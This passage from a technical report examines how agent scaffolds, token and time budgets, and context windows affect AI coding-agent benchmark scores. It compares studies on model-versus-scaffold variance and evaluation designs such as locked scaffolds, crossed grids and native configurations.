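| Kimi K3 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 52.9 |
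| GLM-5.2 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 | 65.9 | 44.7 |

SimpleAgent did better with five of the six models, but OpenHands hit the limits on 83 of its 510 runs, compared with 9 for SimpleAgent. On one task, Kimi K3 was correct every time when it answered in a single response, but all five of its OpenHands runs used up their tokens before submitting anything.

Over all runs, SimpleAgent was correct in 355 of 510 (69.6%) and OpenHands in 322 (63.1%). Among only the runs that submitted an answer, OpenHands was correct more often, at 75.8% compared with 70.9% for SimpleAgent. The second comparison probably overstates OpenHands's relative accuracy, since it likely ran out of tokens on harder tasks. Still, OpenHands would have matched SimpleAgent's total if 33 of its 83 stopped runs had succeeded with more tokens.

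Nearly all the stopped runs hit the token limit, which counted resent input at full weight. In the earlier example, an agent would use two million tokens in about 54 calls, well short of 200 iterations. A lower limit on cumulative tokens therefore penalises scaffolds that make many small calls, even if caching makes those calls cheap. However, OpenHands also cost more than SimpleAgent with all six models. With Opus 5, the full set of runs cost $74.15 on OpenHands and $38.54 on SimpleAgent.

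The token limit isn't the only possible reason for the gap, because the scaffolds differed in other ways too. For example, OpenHands had internet access and SimpleAgent didn't.

### Small context windows

A context window limits how much the model can read in one call, while a token budget covers the whole run. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) varied the window and one scaffold's way of managing it. The control version kept the full history and stopped when the history no longer fitted. The modified version began shortening old tool results once the window was half full, but left the newest four intact. It also told the model to try something else when the model repeated itself, and prevented a few common command problems.

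Both versions ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with 480 seconds per attempt:

| Context window | Solved by control version | Solved by modified version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

The modified scaffold solved many more tasks than the control version in the smallest context window and the same number in the largest. The control version solved 59 fewer tasks in the smallest window than in the largest, and the modified scaffold made up about half of that difference. The same changes also helped three other models in the smallest window, including Devstral, which went from 22 solved tasks to 53.

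In the 20,480-token window, the modified version's gain came with about twice as many calls, about twice as many input tokens and a total running time of 4.6 hours instead of 1.3. Much of this difference is because the control version stopped when its window was full. Codex, Aider and OpenHands summarise their history instead of stopping, so the gap between two of them would probably be smaller. The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from shortening old results rather than the other changes.

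When an evaluator gives every scaffold a small context window, perhaps to run models on a local machine, the comparison largely tests how well the scaffolds manage context. A large window avoids this, but evaluators still need to check its settings. Buchanan and colleagues found that with Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, Terminus-2 sometimes summarised too late to leave room for another turn, so they made it start earlier for those models.

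### Telling agents about the limit

An agent that knows its limit might plan better, and some scaffolds provide this information while others don't. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested whether it helps small open models fix bugs in short programs. Their main experiment used a token limit that allowed roughly two attempts:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
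|---|---|
| No tight limit | 73.5% |
| Limit, nothing said about it | 53.5% |
| Limit, plus an unrelated sentence | 60.7% |
| Limit, plus a sentence stating it | 57.9% |

The limit lowered the share of solved tasks by 20 percentage points but cut the tokens per solved task by a factor of about 12. Stating the limit seems to help if we compare the last row with the second, but an unrelated sentence of similar length helped slightly more.

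*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that showing an agent how many of its 50 tool calls remained raised its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 18.6 points, to 55.4%. Fifty calls leave much more room for planning than two attempts, which may explain the different result. But the comparison was with the standard agent, so some of the gain could have come from receiving regular messages, whatever they contained. Until there is better evidence, evaluators should tell every agent about the limit or tell none.

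### METR's check on its token budgets

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is roughly the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe.

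METR gave Opus 4.5 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million in every scaffold, and added messages to Claude Code and Codex showing how many tokens were left. Neither commercial scaffold was clearly better than the one it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

METR checked whether its token limit had put Claude Code and Codex at a disadvantage, since they might need more tokens than METR's own scaffolds. It plotted each agent's score against token use, counting runs as failures until they finished. Opus 4.5's curve in Claude Code hadn't levelled off much, so METR measured that combination again with 32 million tokens. The preliminary new result was almost the same, which suggests that the original limit wasn't lowering Claude Code's score.

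METR's test doesn't show how the products compare in ordinary use. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR thinks extra prompting against giving up early could have moderately improved the performance of both scaffolds.

### Drawing and reading a score–budget curve

A plot like METR's shows how a comparison depends on the limit, and an evaluator can make one without running every agent at every budget. The method is to give each agent a generous limit, then record whether it solved each task and how much it had used when it finished. For N tasks, the score at budget b is:

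score(b) = (tasks solved using no more than b) / N

A budget can limit tokens, dollars, minutes or model calls. Token and dollar usage is best recorded at a shared gateway that handles every model request, so that the count includes helper agents and doesn't depend on each scaffold's own counter. Recording fresh input, cached input and output separately also lets readers apply current prices.

*ScienceIDE* (2026) includes curves of this kind for 15 models, each in Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI, on 85 scientific programming tasks. Two of the agents had these success rates:

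| Time used | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 49.6% | 25.9% |
| 20 minutes | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| 60 minutes | 63.1% | 67.1% |

The curves cross at about 31 minutes. Astra would have ranked first under a 20-minute limit and Fable under a one-hour limit, although the final gap is small and Fable attempted each task only once.

A curve that rises early shows that the agent solves many of its tasks on a small budget, and the curve's height at the right shows how much the agent can solve on a large one. If one scaffold's curve is higher at every budget, that scaffold ranks first whatever the limit. If a curve is still climbing at the end, the limit was probably too low for that agent. A sudden jump just before the end may mean that the agent had information about its remaining budget and rushed to submit its work.

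These curves only estimate what would happen under a shorter limit. An agent that knew it had ten minutes might skip some checks and submit sooner. Unfinished work passed in 11.8% of the timed-out runs that Buchanan and colleagues graded, so counting every unfinished run as a failure makes the early part of the curve slightly too low. An evaluator can test the estimate by rerunning a sample of tasks under a shorter limit, ideally one close to where the curves cross.

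## How much of the score comes from the scaffold

When researchers keep the model the same and change the scaffold, some find almost no difference in score and others find gaps of more than 40 percentage points. Four studies from 2026 show how far the results diverge:

- Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffold configurations on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, to test their claim that scaffolds often matter more than models. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) was 7.8 times as large across scaffolds as across models.
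- Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public leaderboard results. Among models and scaffolds that appear in several combinations, the model accounts for 81–91% of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 5–14%.
- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 2.7% of the variance in outcomes to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold, based on three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks.
- Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, ran three small models in six scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model's best scaffold beat its worst by 28 to 44 points.

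These results conflict less than they seem to. The first three are shares or ratios, so they depend on how much the chosen models and scaffolds differ, and they don't all measure the same kind of variance.

### Splitting nine scores by hand

Zhang and colleagues built the three configurations themselves. The minimal one keeps the full history and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one shortens the history, retrieves relevant older steps and retries. The full one also has the model check its work at every step, watches for repeated actions and can go back to an earlier checkpoint. These are the resolve rates in percent, averaged over two runs:

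| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Each score is the sum of four parts. GPT-5.4's 55.0 in the minimal configuration is the overall average of 58.1, plus 0.9 for the model, minus 4.9 for the scaffold, plus 0.9 that neither explains. The final 0.9 combines the interaction between model and scaffold with chance variation.

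Squaring each part and averaging over the nine scores gives a variance of 0.6 for the model, 16.7 for the scaffold and 1.8 for the interaction. The scaffold accounts for 88% of the total variance, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the ratio of 7.8 differently. They averaged the variances along the three rows, which gives 18.5, then did the same for the columns, which gives 2.4. Both numbers include the interaction (16.7 + 1.8 and 0.6 + 1.8), which makes up about three quarters of what they call model variance. Without the interaction, the ratio would be about 30.

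The design made a high scaffold share likely. The researchers chose the three models because they were within 0.8 points of each other on a coding leaderboard, while the scaffolds ranged from bare to elaborate. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every configuration would leave the scaffold's effect in points unchanged, but its share would fall from 88% to 18% and the model's share would rise from 3% to 81%.

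### How many ranking reversals could be noise

Zhang and colleagues also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons. Each comparison takes two models and two configurations, and a reversal means that a different model wins in each configuration. The gaps between the models show where the reversals come from:

| Gap in points | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 minus GPT-5.4 | −2.5 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
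| GLM-5.1 minus Kimi K2.6 | +0.5 | −2.5 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 minus Kimi K2.6 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +3.0 |

Three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. Both half-point gaps were ties in the first run, so the first run has only three reversals. The three reversals that don't depend on a half-point gap all come from GLM-5.1 taking the lead in the full configuration.

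Whether the three remaining reversals are real depends on how much the scores vary by chance. The two runs of each combination never differ by more than one point, which would make the reversals fairly convincing, but such close agreement is surprising. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points between repeats on 500 tasks, equivalent to about 1.6 to 4.0 points on 100 tasks. With that much variation, two runs would usually differ by more than one point.

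With a standard deviation of 2.9 points per run, chance alone would produce an interaction as large as the one in this grid. At the upper end of the range, all six reversals could be noise, but the average gain of 10 points from the minimal to the full configuration would still be too large for chance to explain.

### Bulut's model, term by term

Bulut uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing and separates students' ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, the runs on a leaderboard are the students and the tasks are the questions. The formula for run a on task j is:

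logit P = β₀ + μₘ + γₛ + δₐ − xⱼᵀβ − εⱼ

P is the probability that the run solves the task. The logit is ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 at 50% and about 1.1 at 75%. The other terms are:

- β₀, a constant that sets the overall level
- μₘ, the effect of the model, which is the same in every scaffold
- γₛ, the effect of the scaffold, which is the same for every model
- δₐ, the pair effect, meaning whatever part of the run's ability the model and scaffold don't explain
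- xⱼᵀβ, the part of the task's difficulty that known features predict, such as which project it comes from
- εⱼ, the rest of the task's difficulty

In an invented example, if the model's effect is +1.0, the scaffold's is +0.3 and the effect of pairing them is −0.2, the run's ability is 1.1. If the constant and the task's difficulty together subtract 0.6, the logit is 0.5 and the chance of success is 62%.

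The method estimates how widely each effect varies, assuming that each follows a normal distribution. The shares divide only the variance in ability, so task difficulty isn't part of the total. Bulut fitted the formula to runs from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, runs with one disclosed model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
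| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The pair effect includes interaction, but also chance and any differences the labels don't record, such as a newer scaffold version or more attempts. Faulty data can inflate it too. Two SWE-bench runs had task files that contradicted their reported scores, and including them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

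### When a model appears in only one scaffold

On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a company submits its own model in its own scaffold and neither appears anywhere else, a good score shows only that the combination works. Readers can't tell from the score whether a strong model ran in an average scaffold or an average model ran in a strong one.

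The formula still produces a split for such a run by applying the overall shares of 53% for the model, 38% for the scaffold and 9% for the pair. A combined ability of +2.0 would be split into about 1.06, 0.76 and 0.18. Because this relies on the assumption that the run follows the overall pattern, the run provides no evidence about whether those shares are right.

Some of the problem comes from 34 runs whose developers didn't disclose the model. Bulut counted each of those runs as using a separate model, which could therefore appear in only one scaffold.

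To keep only runs where the effects of model and scaffold can be separated, Bulut repeatedly removed any run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model. This left the 35 crossed runs, with 10 models and 10 scaffolds. Their split of 81% for the model and 14% for the scaffold is more trustworthy than the split for all runs, but it is still rough, with 95% intervals of 54–93% for the model and 2–39% for the scaffold.

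The scaffold's share also fell partly because the model variance grew. The scaffold variance fell from 1.19 in all runs to 0.85 in the crossed runs, while the model variance rose from 1.66 to 5.11. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, scaffolds would still account for 30% of the total variance in the crossed runs. The models in the 35 crossed runs may differ more in ability.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides stronger evidence because more than half of its 55 models were run in several scaffolds and most runs attempted each task five times. The interval for the scaffold's share across all its runs is 4–14%.

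The scaffold can have a large effect even though its share of the variance is small. Its variance of 0.85 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.92 on the logit scale, so moving from an average scaffold to one that is one standard deviation better would raise the chance of solving a borderline task from 50% to about 72%. The scaffold's share is small because the models differ even more.

### Outcomes instead of abilities

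The percentages in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* are much smaller because they are shares of the variance in individual outcomes, where each attempt counts as 1 if it solved the task and 0 if it didn't. The task accounts for 31.7% of this variance, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the interaction for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% is variation between attempts that none of these explains.

Even a large difference between models would look small on this measure. If one model solves 50% of the tasks and another solves 70%, the choice of model explains only about 4% of the variance in outcomes. The rest comes from differences between solved and unsolved tasks within each model's results.

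Leaving out the task and the unexplained variance makes the result comparable to the others. The model then accounts for 80% of the remaining variance, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%, close to Bulut's split for the crossed SWE-bench runs. If the task and the unexplained variance were counted in the grid from Zhang and colleagues, the scaffold would explain only about 0.7% of the variance in outcomes, and the model about 0.02%.

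The 88% from one study and the 0.3% from the other correspond to 0.7% and 0.3% on the same scale. The scaffold mattered more in the first study, but by a factor of roughly two, not the 300 you would get by comparing the published numbers directly.

### Six scaffolds with small models

Zhao and colleagues chose models that a team could run on a single high-end graphics card. Each combination attempted the same 100 tasks once, so these numbers are both counts and percentages:

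| Model | OpenHands | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | SWE-agent | Agentless | AutoCodeRover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 63 | 61 | 57 | 22 | 39 | 19 | 43.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 42 | 51 | 49 | 51 | 23 | 28 | 40.7 |
| Devstral-Small | 54 | 44 | 22 | 31 | 17 | 27 | 32.5 |

Splitting this grid in the same way gives 56% for the scaffold, 10% for the model and 34% for their interaction and chance together. Chance could explain at most about 15% of that 34%, so the interaction is substantial.

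The clearest case is SWE-agent, which solved 51 tasks with GLM-4.7-Flash but only 22 with Qwen3-Coder-Next. In OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 21 more tasks than GLM-4.7-Flash. Qwen3-Coder-Next has the highest average of the three models across the six scaffolds, but an evaluator who used only SWE-agent would have ranked it last.

This may be because Qwen3-Coder-Next often stopped making progress in SWE-agent or ran out of steps or tokens before finishing a fix. The run records show this in 95% of its failures there, compared with 32% of its failures in OpenHands and 35% of GLM-4.7-Flash's failures in SWE-agent. Qwen3-Coder-Next also made a median of 169 calls per task in SWE-agent, more than any other combination of model and scaffold.

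However, this category includes agents that got stuck in loops and agents that might have finished with a higher limit. Zhao and colleagues adjusted some limits during the study to stop very long runs, and the limits weren't equivalent across scaffolds. They also note that Qwen3-Coder-Next's published results in three scaffolds range only from 70.6% to 71.3%. The scaffolds and settings behind those results may have suited the model better.

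The researchers also put Agentless and AutoCodeRover at a disadvantage. They left out the step in which Agentless tests its patches, had it produce only one candidate, and removed a test phase from AutoCodeRover. Excluding these two scaffolds lowers the scaffold's share from 56% to 31% and raises the share for interaction and chance to 51%. Among the other four scaffolds, the pairing of model and scaffold mattered more than either did on its own.

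### The large gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Some of the largest gaps that Zhang and colleagues cite come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the leaderboard's paper, supports the general pattern. SWE-agent beat the general-purpose scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons where both ran the same model. But the nine models listed in the paper don't include Sonnet 4.5, so the gap for that model must come from elsewhere, perhaps a later update to the public leaderboard. The paper shows the gaps for individual models only in a chart.

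These gaps are probably real, but their sizes are uncertain. The benchmark is a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, so each task is worth two percentage points, and most combinations ran only once. A gap between 68% and 34% has a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 52 points if the two results are independent.

The comparison is also unusually demanding for the general-purpose scaffold, which Kapoor and colleagues used with the same set-up for customer service and for reproducing scientific papers. SWE-agent was built for fixing code. The gap shows what a specialised coding scaffold can add, but the difference between two specialised scaffolds could be much smaller.

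Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison of two coding scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard scaffold. Different teams ran these tests, though, so other settings may have differed too.

### Why the shares differ so much

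Putting the three grids on one scale makes the differences easier to explain. The numbers in parentheses are standard deviations in percentage points, which show the size of each effect regardless of the total:

| Grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% (0.7) | 88% (4.1) | 9% (1.3) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 80% (3.8) | 9% (1.3) | 11% (1.5) |
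| Zhao and colleagues, six scaffolds | 10% (4.7) | 56% (11.3) | 34% (8.8) |
| Zhao and colleagues, four scaffolds | 18% (5.6) | 31% (7.5) | 51% (9.6) |

**The model's share of the variance depends heavily on which models are compared.** In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, most of the variance between models comes from Inkling, which scored well below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Without Inkling, the model's share falls from 80% to 33%, and the remaining scores are so close that much of the variation is probably chance. Leaderboards usually include a wide range of models, which helps explain why Bulut finds such high model shares.

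**The scaffolds also differ more in some studies than in others.** The minimal configuration from Zhang and colleagues lacked even basic retries, and two of the six scaffolds in *Pairing Matters* ran without their usual testing steps. The three scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* all let the model choose its own actions and run tests. Leaderboard teams tend to submit combinations of model and scaffold that work well, so bad pairings are probably rare in Bulut's data.

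The scaffold may also matter less for a strong model, which can recover from a poor tool or a confusing error message. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. But a strong model can still do much worse with a scaffold that doesn't suit it. Qwen3-Coder-Next had the best average of the small models and also the largest gap between scaffolds, at 44 points.

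Very high scores leave little room for scaffolds to differ, so easy tasks can hide their effect. On the 51 hardest tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the gap between scaffolds grows to 2.0 points for GLM-5.3, 7.8 for Kimi K3 and 21.6 for Inkling. But the gaps between models also grow, and the scaffold's share is 7%, slightly lower than on the full set. Easy tasks therefore make the scaffold's effect look smaller in points, but they don't explain its small share.

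For strong models in mature scaffolds, the evidence suggests that changing the scaffold makes a fairly small difference to the score on most tasks. Vats and Golev's pass rates for the same model, for example, differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds. Gaps of 30 points or more mostly involve small models, stripped-down or general-purpose scaffolds, or a poor match between model and scaffold.

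### Whether the two effects simply add up

If model and scaffold effects are additive, a good scaffold is good for every model, and an evaluator can predict a new combination's score from results for that model and that scaffold. Otherwise, the evaluator has to test the combination itself.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) argues for additivity, using Bulut's formula without the pair effect. The paper tests the formula on combinations of model and scaffold that were left out of the data used to fit it, though each model and scaffold appeared there in other combinations. Accuracy here is the chance that a random success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 for using only each task's average success rate and 0.949 for a version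 fitted to all the results.

This shows that the formula predicts well, but it is a weak test of whether the two abilities add. Ge and colleagues also tried replacing the sum with the higher of the two, and then with the lower. These are very different ideas about how agents work, but each scored 0.937, compared with 0.939 for the sum. The scores are close because much of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard.

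Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from SWE-bench Verified submissions. For pairs of models that had run in the same two scaffolds, they checked whether the gap between the scaffolds was the same for both models. After correcting for multiple tests, the gap differed significantly in six of nine cases. In two of them, the better scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the worse one for GPT-4o.

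One of those reversals shows how much this evidence can depend on which submissions are counted. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent from the software company EPAM solved more tasks than Agentless. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved more, and the gap between the scaffolds shifted by 75.5 tasks out of 500. But EPAM's result with Claude is an average of three submissions, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. With only the lowest of these, the shift would have been 10.5 tasks and Agentless would have led with both models. The significance test accounts for the choice of tasks but not for changes between versions of the same agent.

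An additive formula also explains 98.9% of the variance in the scores that Liu and colleagues used for a related analysis, but this is weak evidence for additivity. The analysis had only 20 combinations of 10 scaffolds and 7 models, and the formula needs 16 separate numbers to describe them, so it would fit closely almost regardless of whether the effects of scaffold and model are additive.

The two sides also use different scales. Suppose a scaffold adds exactly 1 to every model's logit. On one task, it would raise one model's chance of success from 50% to 73% and another's from 90% to 96%. The effect is additive on the logit scale of Ge and colleagues but looks like an interaction when measured in tasks solved. The difference in scale could explain some of the six significant cases, but not the reversals, because a scaffold that is better for every model on one scale is also better for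 every model on the other.

Bulut's results fall between these positions. Leaving out the pair effect makes the formula fit significantly worse on both benchmarks, so the effects of model and scaffold aren't strictly additive. But they are close enough to additive for useful predictions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the formula predicted a run's score from its model and scaffold with an average error of 4.1 points. Using the average of the same model's other runs gave an error of 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold helped only a little.

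Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs are better evidence that a scaffold's effect can depend heavily on the model. Qwen3-32B scored 7.5 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent, while Devstral-2 scored 28.6 points lower. These are ten-run averages, so chance can't explain the reversal.

Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may become less accurate as developers train models for particular scaffolds. Devstral-Small may be an example, since Mistral developed it with the company behind OpenHands. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it scored below GLM-4.7-Flash in five of the six scaffolds but beat it by 12 points in OpenHands.

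## Choosing a design: one scaffold, a full grid or each agent's own settings

An evaluator can run every model in one scaffold, cross several models with several scaffolds, or run each agent in its native configuration. These designs answer different questions. The table assumes three models and three scaffolds, with 100 tasks and three runs of each task:

| Design | Question it answers | Runs | Main weakness |
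|---|---|---|---|
| Locked scaffold | Which model is best in this scaffold? | 900 | The scaffold may suit some models better |
| Crossed grid | How much do the model, the scaffold and their pairing matter? | 2,700 | High cost, and some pairings may not work |
| Native configurations | Which finished agent is best? | 900 | The cause of a difference stays unknown |

### Running every model in one scaffold

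The usual choices for a locked scaffold are mini-swe-agent and Terminus-2. Bulut advises leaderboards to run every new model in a reference scaffold such as mini-swe-agent, and every new scaffold with a few strong models. Each new model or scaffold then needs only a few sets of runs.

The best evidence for a reference scaffold comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Bulut estimated the ability of 25 models from their runs in other scaffolds, then compared the estimates with the same models' results in Terminus-2. The correlation was 0.95, so models rank in much the same order in Terminus-2 as in the other scaffolds. But even with a high correlation across a wide range of models, models with similar ability can still rank in a different order, and those are often the models people want to compare.

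The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows how much this can matter. These are resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, in percent:

| Model | SWE-agent | mini-swe-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2 | 70.8 | – |
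| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 72.6 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next comes sixth in SWE-agent and second in mini-swe-agent. Many of the gaps between models are small enough to be chance, but its score relative to Sonnet 4.5 shifts by 8.1 points, which is probably too much to be chance. The Qwen team trained its model on recorded runs from all three scaffolds, which may be why its scores hardly vary.

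### Why a neutral scaffold may not exist

A model trained on recorded runs learns the conventions of the scaffold that produced them, such as tool names and the format of tool calls. Another scaffold may use different conventions.

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested how much this matters. The DCAS program translates each request from a scaffold into the format the model expects and translates the reply back, so the scaffold needs no changes. This let the researchers run open-weight models in Claude Code, which normally uses Anthropic's models.

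They compared four fine-tuned models with the two base models behind them on SWE-bench Verified, with up to 100 turns per task. SWE-Lego and Nebius had learned from OpenHands runs, and SERA and Nex-N1 from other material. These are the resolve rates in percent:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
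| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Both models trained on OpenHands runs did worse in every other scaffold. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls. Nebius beat its base model in every scaffold, but its gain shrank from 24.5 points in OpenHands to 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent.

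Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, since the base models vary less between scaffolds. The base models do vary less in points, but a model that solves few tasks has fewer points to lose. The score of Qwen3-32B, a base model, falls by 72% from its best scaffold to its worst, a larger relative drop than for three of the four fine-tuned models. Also, most of the OpenHands scores come from published results, and other teams may have used different settings to obtain them.

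The researchers' own training experiment avoids that second problem. They trained another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 576 successful Claude Code runs. Its resolve rate rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They think the model mainly learned Claude Code's way of planning, but acknowledge that tool formats and context handling also differ between scaffolds.

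Training can also change how good a scaffold looks. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained copies of one Qwen model in OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode, and tested each copy in the scaffold it had trained in. Before training, the model scored 64.0% in OpenHands, 62.4% in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenCode. Afterwards the copies scored 70.4%, 68.2% and 66.6%, so the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8. Part of OpenCode's apparent weakness may have been that the model wasn't used to it. (The later scores are each copy's best result during training, so they are somewhat flattering.)

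Du and colleagues also tested KAT-Coder, which another company made by further training a newer Qwen model. KAT-Coder beat that model by 3.4 points in Claude Code and 4.2 in OpenCode but trailed it by 0.4 in OpenHands. An evaluator who used only OpenHands would have seen no benefit from the extra training.

Commercial developers also train models for their own scaffolds. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI engineer Gabriel Chua has acknowledged that the company trains its Codex models directly for the Codex scaffold.

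Developers can reduce the dependence by training on more varied material. The Qwen team did this and then tested whether models could write tool calls in the formats of five unnamed scaffolds. Qwen3-Coder-Next was correct 83% to 98% of the time, depending on the scaffold, while GPT-5.2 ranged from 14% to 84%. The team ran this test itself and had trained its model for the skill, so the comparison favours that model.

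Even a minimal scaffold like mini-swe-agent, which provides only a shell, suits models that have learned to work through one. In the DCAS experiment, all six models had their lowest or second-lowest score with it. Results from a locked scaffold are still useful, but researchers should name the scaffold as part of the finding.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

Of the three designs, only a crossed one can measure the model–scaffold interaction. The smallest version that Zhang and colleagues accept has two models and two scaffolds. The evaluator runs all four pairings with the same task order, environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules, then checks how much the gap between the models changes from one scaffold to the other. Zhang and colleagues also require the scaffolds to differ in a way likely to matter, such as how they shorten the context or recover from errors. Two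 nearly identical scaffolds would make the interaction look small.

They also recommend reporting how often the models' ranking reverses, along with a statistic called partial eta squared:

η²ₚ = SS(interaction) / [SS(interaction) + SS(error)]

SS is a sum of squared deviations, and the error part is the variation that the model, the scaffold and their pairing don't explain. The statistic tends to be too high in small grids, so readers also need the individual scores.

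The cost of a full grid grows with every model and scaffold added. Zhang and colleagues ran nine pairings of model and scaffold on 100 tasks, twice each, for a total of 1,800 runs. They report a total cost of $215.79 but don't make clear whether it covers all the runs or only half of them, so each run cost either 12 or 24 cents. Their limit of 50 steps helped keep the cost low.

An evaluator can save money by leaving out some pairings and predicting their scores. Bulut tried this on simulated leaderboards with 15 models and six scaffolds, where only 30% or 60% of the 90 possible pairings had results. The predictions were off by about 5 points when interactions were small and 14 to 15 points when they were large. A partial grid therefore works well if interactions are small, but the evaluator usually doesn't know in advance whether they are.

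Some pairings of model and scaffold may not work. Thangarajah and colleagues tried to include Codex but excluded it because it stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges with the substituted model and produced no patches. Scoring those runs as zeros would have penalized Codex for what may have been a translation fault. But if evaluators leave out every pairing that fails, the remaining grid will make models and scaffolds look more interchangeable than they are. The best option is to mark the pairing as missing and explain what happened.

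### Each agent in its own configuration

The main argument for native configurations is that people use them and that their makers have often fitted them closely to a model. The coding-tool maker Cursor says it spends weeks adapting its scaffold to each model's strengths and quirks. In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI advises developers of other scaffolds to start from its standard prompt and adopt its patch tool, which it calls "a major lever" for performance. Both companies are describing their own products, but the training results above make the advice plausible.

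OpenAI's guide also says to remove any instruction to announce a plan at the start, because it can make the model stop before the work is finished. But in the DCAS experiments, Qwen3-Coder-30B's resolve rate in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 48.2% when it was asked to write a plan first. Putting the same planning instruction in every prompt could therefore help one model and make another stop early.

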